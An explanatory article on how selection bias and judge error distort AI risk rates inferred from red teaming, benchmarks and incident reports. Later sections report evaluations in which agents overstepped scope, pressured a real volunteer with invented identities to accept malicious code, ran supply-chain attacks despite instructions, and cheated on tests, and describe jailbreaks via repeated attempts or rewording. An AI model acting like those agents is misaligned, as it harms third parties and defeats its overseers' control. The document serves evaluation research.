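# Selection bias in AI risk evaluations and incident reports, and how to bound the rates inferred from them

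## Rates, samples and selection: the basic ideas

In AI safety, a risk rate is the share of an AI system's uses, within a defined population, in which a defined harmful event occurs. The event might be a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a software agent deleting files without permission, and the population might be every conversation a product handles in a month. Developers want these rates when deciding whether to release a system, and regulators want them when judging that decision. Hardly anyone can count the harmful events directly, because nobody reads every conversation, so people infer the rate from the cases they have. Those cases are seldom a random sample of the system's uses. Selection bias is the error that arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on whether it was harmful or on something correlated with harm.

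Most of the available cases come from red teaming, fixed evaluation suites or public records of incidents. Red teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to make a system behave harmfully so as to find its weaknesses. The testers invent the prompts (the inputs they give the model). The practitioners described in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) created their own adversarial datasets and then judged whether the model's answers were harmful. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of their goals that a judge (a person or another program) counts as achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examines a set of 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden content. With no attack technique added, the success rate ranged from 31% for one older open model to 52% for another. The designers gave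 every category equal weight regardless of what real users ask for, so neither figure estimates the share of ordinary requests that go wrong.

An evaluation suite, or benchmark, is a set of test items that people run in the same form on many models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, on safety and other topics, and recorded how the designers had picked the items. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other method. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Even the random samples do not help much here, because the designers drew them from a space of tasks they had defined themselves, which need not resemble any product's traffic.

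Public incident records list cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, drawn from news stories, company disclosures and user complaints. A case is included only if somebody noticed it, connected it with an AI system and made it public. The chance of this, called the reporting probability, may be high for a spectacular failure and close to zero for one that is hard to notice. Incident records also omit the exposure (E), the number of opportunities for an incident to occur, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Thirty recorded incidents could come from a million uses or a billion, and the rate of recorded incidents would be a thousand times higher in the first case.

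### A chat service with 10 million conversations

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a month. An undocumented process selects 50,000 of them for human review, and the reviewers find that 40 of those are harmful. What share of all 10 million conversations is harmful?

The target population is all the uses we want to draw conclusions about, here the 10 million conversations. The risk rate, θ, is the unknown share of them that is harmful. The sample rate, r, is the harmful share of the conversations that reviewers saw, here 40 out of 50,000, or 0.08%. Coverage, c, is the share of the target population that they saw, here 0.5%. The selection mechanism is the unwritten process that picked the 50,000. For simplicity, we assume that reviewers never misjudge a conversation.

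Every harmful conversation is either among the reviewed ones or among the rest. Add the two groups, divide by the total, and the result is

θ = r·c + (rate among unseen cases)·(1 − c)

With the service's numbers put in, that is

θ = 0.0008 × 0.005 + (rate among unseen cases) × 0.995

The product on the left is 0.000004, which is the 40 known cases divided by 10 million conversations. The rest of the overall rate depends on the rate among the 9.95 million conversations that no one read. The identity follows from the law of total probability, and it holds however the conversations were selected. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the same decomposition a "simple but powerful anatomy of the selection problem".

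The reviewers' files contain no information about the rate of harmful conversations among those they did not read. If that rate is 0.001%, about 100 harmful conversations went unread. At 0.08% the number is about 8,000, and at 1% it is 99,500. In all three cases the reviewers could have received the same 50,000 conversations and found the same 40 harmful ones, so studying the files cannot show which rate is correct. Even a guess of 0.08% relies on an assumption about the selection mechanism, that the unread conversations resemble the read ones, and this assumption needs support from outside the sample.

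The problem is worse for test suites than for the chat service. The testers wrote the prompts, so usually none of them belongs to the month's traffic. Coverage is then zero, and the whole of θ is the unseen rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test in which nothing goes wrong limits the rate of harm on the kind of prompts that the testers drew, but places no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the two. The proof constructs a case in which all the harm comes from a region of inputs that the test almost never samples and users constantly reach. Real systems will rarely be this extreme, but ruling out such a case requires knowledge of how test prompts relate to use, which the test result does not provide.

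### Chance error and selection error

If the service had drawn its 50,000 conversations by lottery, the count of 40 would still be partly luck, and another draw could easily have given 34 or 46. This variation is called chance error, and its usual measure, the standard error, is about 0.013 percentage points here. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so drawing 200,000 conversations would halve it.

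Selection error does not shrink as the sample grows. If conversations reach the reviewers mainly because users complained, a bigger review team gets through more complaints, and the sample rate moves closer to the rate among conversations that draw complaints. Since Koopmans formalized the distinction in 1949, econometricians have separated statistical imprecision, which comes from having a finite sample, from identification problems, which would remain even if the sample grew without limit. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the identification problem is often the larger of the two and that only better data can reduce it.

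US vaccination surveys show unusually clearly how wrong a large, unrepresentative sample can be, because the government kept its own count of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A panel with about 1,000 responses per wave, recruited from a near-complete list of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, yet its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37% on average, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

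Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error, which also works for the chat service:

sample rate − true rate = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. For the chat service, the square root is about 14. Suppose the true rate is 0.04%, half of what the reviewers found. Then σ is about 0.02, and a correlation of about 0.0014 produces the whole error. Most analysts would round that correlation to zero, but it is enough to double the estimated rate. The square root approaches zero as n approaches N, so selection error nearly disappears when the reviewers have read almost everything. A large n does little to reduce the error if it is still a small fraction of N.

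### Ignorable selection and weighting

Statisticians call selection ignorable when a conversation's chance of review is unrelated to whether it is harmful. The unseen rate then equals the sample rate, apart from chance error, and the identity reduces to θ = r. Choosing conversations at random ensures this. The service can also correct for selection that differs between groups it can tell apart, such as languages or types of account, as long as selection is unrelated to harm within each group and the service knows how large the groups are. It can then estimate a rate for each group and average the rates, weighted by group size.

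Selection is non-ignorable when harm still affects the chance of review after accounting for all recorded differences between conversations. This is probably the case for a chat service. Complaints and automatic filters make harmful conversations more likely to be reviewed. But users who want forbidden content have reason to phrase their requests to evade the filters, and will not complain when they get it, which makes review less likely. Without a record of how conversations were selected, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

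A selection mechanism that favours harmful cases does no damage if its probabilities are known. Suppose that the service had kept records after all, and that they read as follows. A filter flagged 200,000 conversations. Staff reviewed a random one in five of these, which makes 40,000, and a random one in 980 of the other 9.8 million, which makes 10,000. Of the 40 harmful conversations, 38 had a flag and 2 did not. Each reviewed conversation then stands for as many as its selection probability implies:

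38 × 5 + 2 × 980 = 2,150

That is an estimated rate of about 0.02%, roughly a quarter of the raw 0.08%. The correction removes the selection error but increases chance error, because two unflagged conversations now account for nine tenths of the estimate, and a third such conversation would have raised it by almost half. The correction also requires every conversation to have had some chance of review. If the service never reviews business customers' conversations, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

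When selection probabilities are unknown, people often compare the sample with the population on a few recorded traits and give more weight to the types that are underrepresented. This works only if selection is ignorable within those types. The second large survey that Bradley and colleagues examined, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, weighted its respondents by age, sex, education, race and household size. The weighted sample matched the adult population on education, but its estimate of vaccination was still 14 percentage points too high. A service that reweights its reviewed conversations by country and language runs the same risk.

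In the example as first told, the mechanism is unknown, so the service can neither assume that selection is ignorable nor compute weights. It also can't estimate the mechanism from its data, because the chance that a harmful conversation gets reviewed is 40 divided by the number of all harmful conversations, which is the number it is trying to find. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) states more generally that when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, neither that chance nor the average outcome can generally be determined from the data. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ only because they had the official count of doses, and the chat service has no such count of harmful conversations.

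### Partial identification

Analysts in this position have usually picked an assumption strong enough to give a single number and reported that number. In partial identification, the analyst instead reports every value of θ that is compatible with the data and with assumptions he or she is prepared to defend. The result is a range, wider than a point but narrower than 0 to 100% if the data are of any use. The analyst can begin by assuming nothing about the unseen cases, which gives the worst-case bounds, and then see how far a stated assumption narrows them. One such assumption is a limit on how much more likely a failing case is to enter the sample than a non-failing one (the selection odds ratio).

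The idea has scattered forerunners from the 1930s onwards, but the systematic theory began with the economist Charles Manski and a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) recounts that the investigators interviewed 106 men and six months later could find only 64, of whom 21 had a home. The standard procedure was to treat the missing 42 as if they were like the 64, which gives a rate of 33%. Manski recalls in the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Charles Manski for incorporating uncertainty* (2026) that he suspected the missing men were worse off. He worked out what the survey could establish without assuming that the two groups were alike.

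Such ranges have long been criticized as too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up for that reason. The criticism is fair, and the chat service's range will be very wide because its coverage is only 0.5%. Manski replies that a wide range honestly reflects how little the data settle. An analyst can always narrow the range by making stronger assumptions, but doing so makes the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

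## Stating exactly which rate is wanted

The chat service's reviewers counted harmful conversations. They could instead have counted harmful responses, or users who received one, and each count gives a different rate for the same month. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10 million conversations really were harmful, with one harmful response in each. That is 0.04% of conversations. If the average conversation contains five responses, it is 0.008% of responses. If the service has 2 million users and each harmful conversation involved a different user, 0.2% of users received a harmful response. If the same 400 users had all 4,000 conversations, only 0.02% did. All these figures are correct, and the largest is 25 times the smallest. An analyst therefore has to choose the estimand, the exact population quantity to be estimated, before inferring a rate.

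### The unit of analysis

The right unit depends on the decision. To estimate how many people get dangerous medical advice, a developer needs a rate per user. For a software agent, which carries out a task in many steps, the natural unit is usually the whole run, because deleting a database ruins the run even if every other step goes well. If an agent takes 200 steps per run and one run in 50 contains a single harmful step, it fails in 2% of runs but only 0.01% of steps.

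In red teaming, a trial could also be a whole campaign. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, Kaur would count them as one trial because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator and no shared knowledge. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting the prompts as separate trials.

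Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the document describing the model and its testing, is an early example of mixing two units, prompts and responses. The model was released in July 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot*, 2023). Kaur recounts that Anthropic ran it on 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases in which it gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to every prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses but reported a count of prompts.

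Users receive responses, so the per-response rate is closer to what matters in deployment, but readers can't calculate it from the card, which omits the number of harmful responses. They can still bound it. If one harmful response out of five was enough for a prompt to be counted, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the 1,640. Neither end of that range can be exactly right, because Anthropic noted that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts. Such omissions are common. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm.

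### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research explain what red-team figures estimate. They begin with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these percentages because they suggest how future patients might fare. An attack success rate likewise matters as an estimate of something beyond the test, which the researchers call the attack success probability, α.

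The definition of α depends on a probabilistic threat model, which has three components. The success criteria determine whether any given response to a prompt counts as undesirable. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests are of interest and how often each occurs. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and anything else that governs the attempt, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target system. An analyst also needs an aggregation rule for combining several attempts at the same goal into one result. Changing any of these makes α a different quantity, even if the AI model stays the same.

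In practice, a test approximates the goal distribution with a finite list of prompts and the success criteria with a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are comparable. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second is that the rates are valid measurements of those estimands. They are not valid if the judge is unreliable, or if complying with a supposedly harmful request breaks no rule, as with many of the 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues.

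A precise definition of undesirable behaviour is not necessarily a sensible one. The paper points out that testers could define it as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

Comparing categories of harm raises the same difficulty as comparing rival systems. If a model complies with more of the adult-content prompts in a test than of the hate-speech prompts, the testers may have written easier prompts about adult content. If both sets of prompts represent the harmful requests that users actually make, a higher rate means that the product complies more often with that kind of request in real use. A deployment decision usually needs an estimand of this kind.

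None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples, because one reproducible failure proves that a system can fail, whatever the distribution of goals tested. The problem arises when testers treat an attack success rate as a property of the system.

### Repeated attempts

Testers often try each goal many times and count it as achieved if any attempt works. The attack success rate then rises with the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

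1 − (1 − p)^K

For a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, that is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods. The researchers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for an established one. They generated 392 responses to each prompt with their own method and scored the most promising, but generated only one response per prompt with the established method. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them does not show which method works better.

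Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They reused Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts and the older open model on which a single try had succeeded 31% of the time. They sent the prompts unaltered, sampled 50 responses to each, and counted a prompt as a success if any of the responses succeeded. By that measure, 83% of the prompts succeeded. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may have come from repeated attempts.

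The formula above can't reliably convert a single-attempt rate into a repeated-attempt rate, because p differs between prompts. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do, the success rate is 20% after one attempt at each prompt and still 20% after 49. If every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is also 20%, but 49 attempts at each give almost 100%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested models under 49 different settings, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% in most of them, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts varied with the setting. Converting between the rates requires results for each prompt, which testers seldom publish.

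A success rate is also ambiguous when testers have several techniques to choose from. Suppose three techniques each work on a different third of the goals. The rate is 100% if testers can use the best technique for each goal, but 33% if they must use the single best technique for every goal. Researchers have used the label "top-1" for both calculations.

The right aggregation rule depends on how the harm comes about. Someone seeking forbidden instructions needs only one good answer and can keep asking, so a single-attempt rate would understate what they can get. The relevant K is the number of tries such a person would make before giving up or losing the account. For a patient who asks once about a drug dose, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one, and a figure based on 392 attempts would greatly exaggerate the risk.

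### When the judge is wrong

Even with the estimand settled, the judge that labels the responses can be wrong. In large tests the judge is usually another AI model, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports a test of a commercial moderation filter on 1,040 responses, 48 of which were labelled successful attacks. The filter flagged three responses, none of them among the 48. It looks for toxic language, and most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in polite words. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge found that an attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%.

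Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If a share α of outputs is harmful, then for single attempts

expected measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two imaginary systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The expected measured rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless outputs, against 90% and 30% for the second:

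0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, when the only difference is in how the judge errs. Judges' errors do vary between systems in practice. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, so Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report a judge's performance separately for each system.

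False positives do the most damage when harm is rare. Suppose the chat service replaces its reviewers with a program that judges all 10 million conversations, so that no selection takes place at all. The true rate is 0.04%, and the program catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which sounds respectable. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.005 × 0.9996 ≈ 0.0053

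or 0.53%, thirteen times the true rate. Of the roughly 53,000 conversations that the program flags, about 50,000 are harmless.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. Testers have to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a group of cases that humans have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way of dividing the labelling effort that narrows the interval.

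The correction works badly with a weak judge. When TPR and FPR are close together, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the numerator. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the difference was about 0.44, which more than doubles an error in the measured rate. The method can fail completely when the judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in commercial use and caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that humans found. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula gives zero or a negative number when the measured rate is zero, whatever the judge's TPR. The one-fifth figure is also in the wrong units, because it is a share of defect patterns, while the formula requires the share of individual defective conversation turns that the judge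 caught.

Calibration sets are themselves samples, and how their cases were selected can bias the corrected rate. A set can safely contain a much larger share of harmful cases than the population, because TPR comes from the harmful cases alone and FPR from the harmless ones alone. When the share of positive cases in the calibration set shifted in the experiments of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the correction's average error stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 0.14. Bias arises if the harmful cases in the set are unusually easy to spot. If the chat service calibrates its program on conversations that users complained about, and users complain about blatant failures, the program will seem to catch more than it really does, and the corrected rate will be too low. Reusing one model's calibration for another is risky for a similar reason. *Bias and Uncertainty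 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the judge to err equally on both models, and in the case of 0.46 and 0.60 it did not.

### From a range for the judge to a range for the rate

Testers rarely know TPR and FPR exactly, but they can often give a range for each. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive these ranges from the human-labelled cases. They start by treating every value of TPR as equally plausible, update on how many harmful cases the judge caught and missed, and take an interval from the resulting distribution. They do the same for FPR with the harmless cases, and the intervals narrow as more cases are labelled.

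Suppose the chat service has labels for 50 harmful conversations, of which its program caught 40, and for 2,000 harmless ones, of which it flagged 10. The 95% intervals are then about 67% to 89% for TPR and 0.27% to 0.92% for FPR. So long as the measured rate lies between FPR and TPR, the corrected rate falls when either of them rises. The highest possible rate therefore comes from the lowest values of both:

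(0.0053 − 0.0027) / (0.67 − 0.0027) ≈ 0.0039

The lower limit comes from the highest values of both. The upper limit for FPR, 0.92%, exceeds the measured rate of 0.53%, so false positives could account for every flag and the lower limit is zero. Although the program has judged all 10 million conversations, the service can conclude only that between zero and about 39,000 were harmful.

The same intervals would matter much less in a red-team test where failures are common. With a measured rate of 30%, the corrected rate would be between 33% and 45%. For rare harms, the most useful step is to measure the false positive rate more precisely by labelling many more harmless conversations.

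Shen and colleagues use their intervals to get a single best estimate rather than bounds. They search for the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the data, while keeping the error rates inside the intervals. This reduced their average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they let the judge's reliability vary with its confidence. They choose 75% intervals, accepting some bias to make the estimate steadier. Someone who wants bounds should use wider intervals, since a 75% interval has a one-in-four chance of missing the true value.

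### Questions to answer before any calculation

Analysts can seldom repair a badly specified rate after the testing or review is done. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their attack success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the necessary detail. The questions below are best answered in writing before testing or reviewing starts. The answers for the chat service define θ in the running example.

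| Question | The chat service's answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as one case? | One conversation, however many harmful responses it contains |
| Which cases should the conclusion cover? | All 10 million conversations in the month |
| What makes a case a failure? | At least one response breaks the service's written safety policy |
| Under what conditions? | The model, filters and settings that users had that month |
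| How do repeated attempts combine? | They do not: a user who tries again in a new conversation adds another case |
| Who judges, and how often does the judge err on this system's outputs? | Staff reviewers, whom the example treats as never wrong |
| Do the numerator and denominator count the same unit? | Yes: 40 harmful conversations out of 50,000 reviewed |

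## How prompts and test suites are chosen, and which way that biases the result

The chat service wants to estimate θ, the harmful share of all its users' conversations in a month. Suppose it hires a red team, which writes 200 requests for forbidden content, sends each one once, and gets harmful answers to 60 of them, or 30%. Suppose also that 10,000 of the month's 10 million conversations contain a request of this kind, that the model gives harmful answers in 30% of those as well, and that nothing else goes wrong. Then 3,000 conversations are harmful, which is 0.03% of the total, so the red team's figure overestimates θ by a factor of 1,000. But a user who badly wants the content can keep asking. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, 20 attempts produce at least one success about 99.9% of the time, so the red team's figure greatly underestimates that user's chance of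 getting the content.

The direction of a selection bias therefore depends on the population the result is applied to. Most of the processes below bias the estimate in opposite directions for ordinary use, where hostile requests are rare, and for people trying hard to cause harm.

### How test prompts differ from real queries

Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words the texts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Prompts within the suites had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between suite prompts and real queries. The test prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to one another as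 to real queries. By two other measures, the suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between the two suites would be weak evidence about deployment.

These figures measure how similar texts are, and a suite unlike real queries could still produce the right failure rate by luck. They also cover only ordinary queries. Real traffic includes deliberate attacks, and a suite that looks very unlike ordinary use could still closely resemble those attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing suites.

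Some test prompts represent neither population. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that the 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues include questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which no provider's policy, reasonably read, forbids. The paper also checks the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy of the time. It finds one prompt that the model clearly could not answer without breaking the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly allowed.

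The usual problem was that a prompt asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as writing campaign scripts, without giving it enough detail to do so. One borderline prompt did not mention politics, and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, responded as if it were about marketing. Llama 3 refused the only prompt that was a clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported attack success above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Harmless prompts inflate the failure rate relative to any population of harmful requests, because a helpful answer to one counts as a failure. The detailed audit covers only one of the 16 categories, so the one-in-ten figure should not be applied to the rest.

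Designers can also remove the most dangerous prompts. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. According to Kaur, its designers removed items with highly sensitive keywords before making a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions, because commercial models' filters would otherwise interfere with the test. If models do worse on the sensitive questions, the error rate on the subset is too low.

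### Searching, paying and stopping

Red-teamers pursue prompts that look promising and abandon the rest. By design, this makes the failure rate they measure far higher than the rate in ordinary use. It may be higher or lower than the rate a determined attacker would get, depending on who searches harder. For example, five experts working for two weeks may find fewer failures than thousands of users sharing tricks for a year.

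A search can also exaggerate the strength of the attack it finds. Some of the attack success rates that Chouldechova and colleagues catalogue come from testers trying many attack templates and reporting the best one's score on the same prompts they used to choose it. Suppose 50 templates all have a true success rate of 20%, and testers try each on 100 prompts. If luck affects each template independently, the best score will be about 29% on average, but the template that earned it would average only 20% on new prompts.

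Developers sometimes pay outsiders for successful attacks. People then submit their successes but not their failed attempts, so nearly every submission shows a model going wrong and, as with public incident records, the denominator is missing. The number of submissions may also understate how many weaknesses the system has. Usually only the first person to report a flaw has a reason to do so, and someone who can profit more from using an attack than from reporting it will not claim the reward.

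Stopping at the first failure biases the rate even if the prompts are a perfectly random sample. Suppose a tester keeps drawing prompts until one produces a harmful answer, then reports one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is p, the reported rate averages

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate of 1%, that is

0.01 × 4.605 / 0.99 ≈ 0.047

or nearly five times too high. The excess comes from testers who happen to hit a failure early and report a very large rate. If they wait for the tenth failure, the average excess is only about a tenth of the true rate. Subtracting one from both the number of failures and the number of attempts removes it altogether, provided that the tester waited for at least two failures.

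The share of goals achieved is not affected in this way, because a goal counts as achieved after one success. But a tester who moves on after that success may miss a much worse answer to the same request.

### Reused prompts and retired tests

Anyone can train a model on a public test suite, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. The model may then learn to refuse the published wordings but not the same requests worded differently. Kaur points to attacks that succeed by rewording or translating requests that models would otherwise refuse. The failure rate measured on reused prompts can therefore be lower than the rate on new requests, especially those from an attacker who looks for wordings that the developer has not seen.

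Contamination, where test material enters the training data, makes a model look more dangerous in tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its whole lead. It is hard to tell how much contamination contributed to the perfect score, because the new flaws may differ in difficulty from the old ones.

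Developers also reuse their own prompts, as when OpenAI retests its models against attacks that testers found earlier. This is a sensible way to check repairs, but it can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 10% of attempts, and testers try the prompts on which the old model failed on the new one. The old model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100% and the new model's is about 10%, though the two are equally safe. Rerunning the old model would reveal the mistake, because it too would fail about 10% of the time. But if each model consistently fails on different prompts, rerunning the old one does not help, and testers have to search for the new model's failures as hard as they searched for the old one's.

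Designers usually retire a test once it is saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly everything right. If a model never fails on 900 of a suite's 1,000 prompts and fails on 20% of the other 100, its failure rate is 2%. Dropping the 900 easy prompts raises the rate to 20% without any change in the model. In capability tests, designers replace solved tasks with tasks that current models cannot do, which lowers measured capability in the same way.

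### Tests with the safeguards removed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

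To measure the models' maximum capability, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. These conditions probably made the rate higher than it would be in the products the public uses. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

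The 8.2% also depends on how many runs each model received. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Weighting all seven models equally would have given an average of 3.4%. Even the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

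AISI examined these 122 runs because a security alert on 28 July drew attention to one of them. It stopped the remaining runs within an hour. Runs investigated because of a failure tend to have a higher failure rate than the institute's evaluations as a whole. AISI has begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

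A wider count comes from AISI's research on cheating, which it defines as taking out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions to complete a task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on cyber evaluations, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI calls its figures lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. They are lower bounds only for these evaluations, and the rate in ordinary office work could be much smaller.

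AISI later moved the experiment into a full simulation. The scenario was a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code enters software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters and was testing for a kind of failure that had already happened. Both choices push the rates above what most users' agents would produce.

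Astra often asked permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have said no, which would have lowered Astra's rate but not the older models' rates, because they never asked. So part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may come from the automated reply. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

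### Hard cases and everyday work

Another test ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Evidently, one difficult test does not reliably predict even which model will behave worse in another.

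A developer could show how far its hard cases are from normal use by reporting how often the model fails in both. OpenAI comes close to this with Astra. Besides the hard test, OpenAI (2026) ran the model through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those its own staff give to Codex, its coding agent. According to Socket, each model drew dozens of serious flags, which for Astra means fewer than one per 500 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost half the time on the hard test but drew only dozens of serious flags in the simulated everyday work.

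Astra scored 0% on the hard test but was still flagged in the simulation, so a hard test does not set an upper limit on everyday failures either. The hard test measured one kind of overreach, and the simulation could detect others. The simulated tasks reflect use by OpenAI's programmers rather than the public. These programmers know the tools well and have little reason to ask for anything forbidden, so the rate among the general public could be higher.

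### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's abilities. It includes writing good instructions, supplying tools and allowing enough computing time. If testers do too little, they can miss a dangerous ability, and the result understates what a determined attacker could get from the model. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on computing changes both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress.

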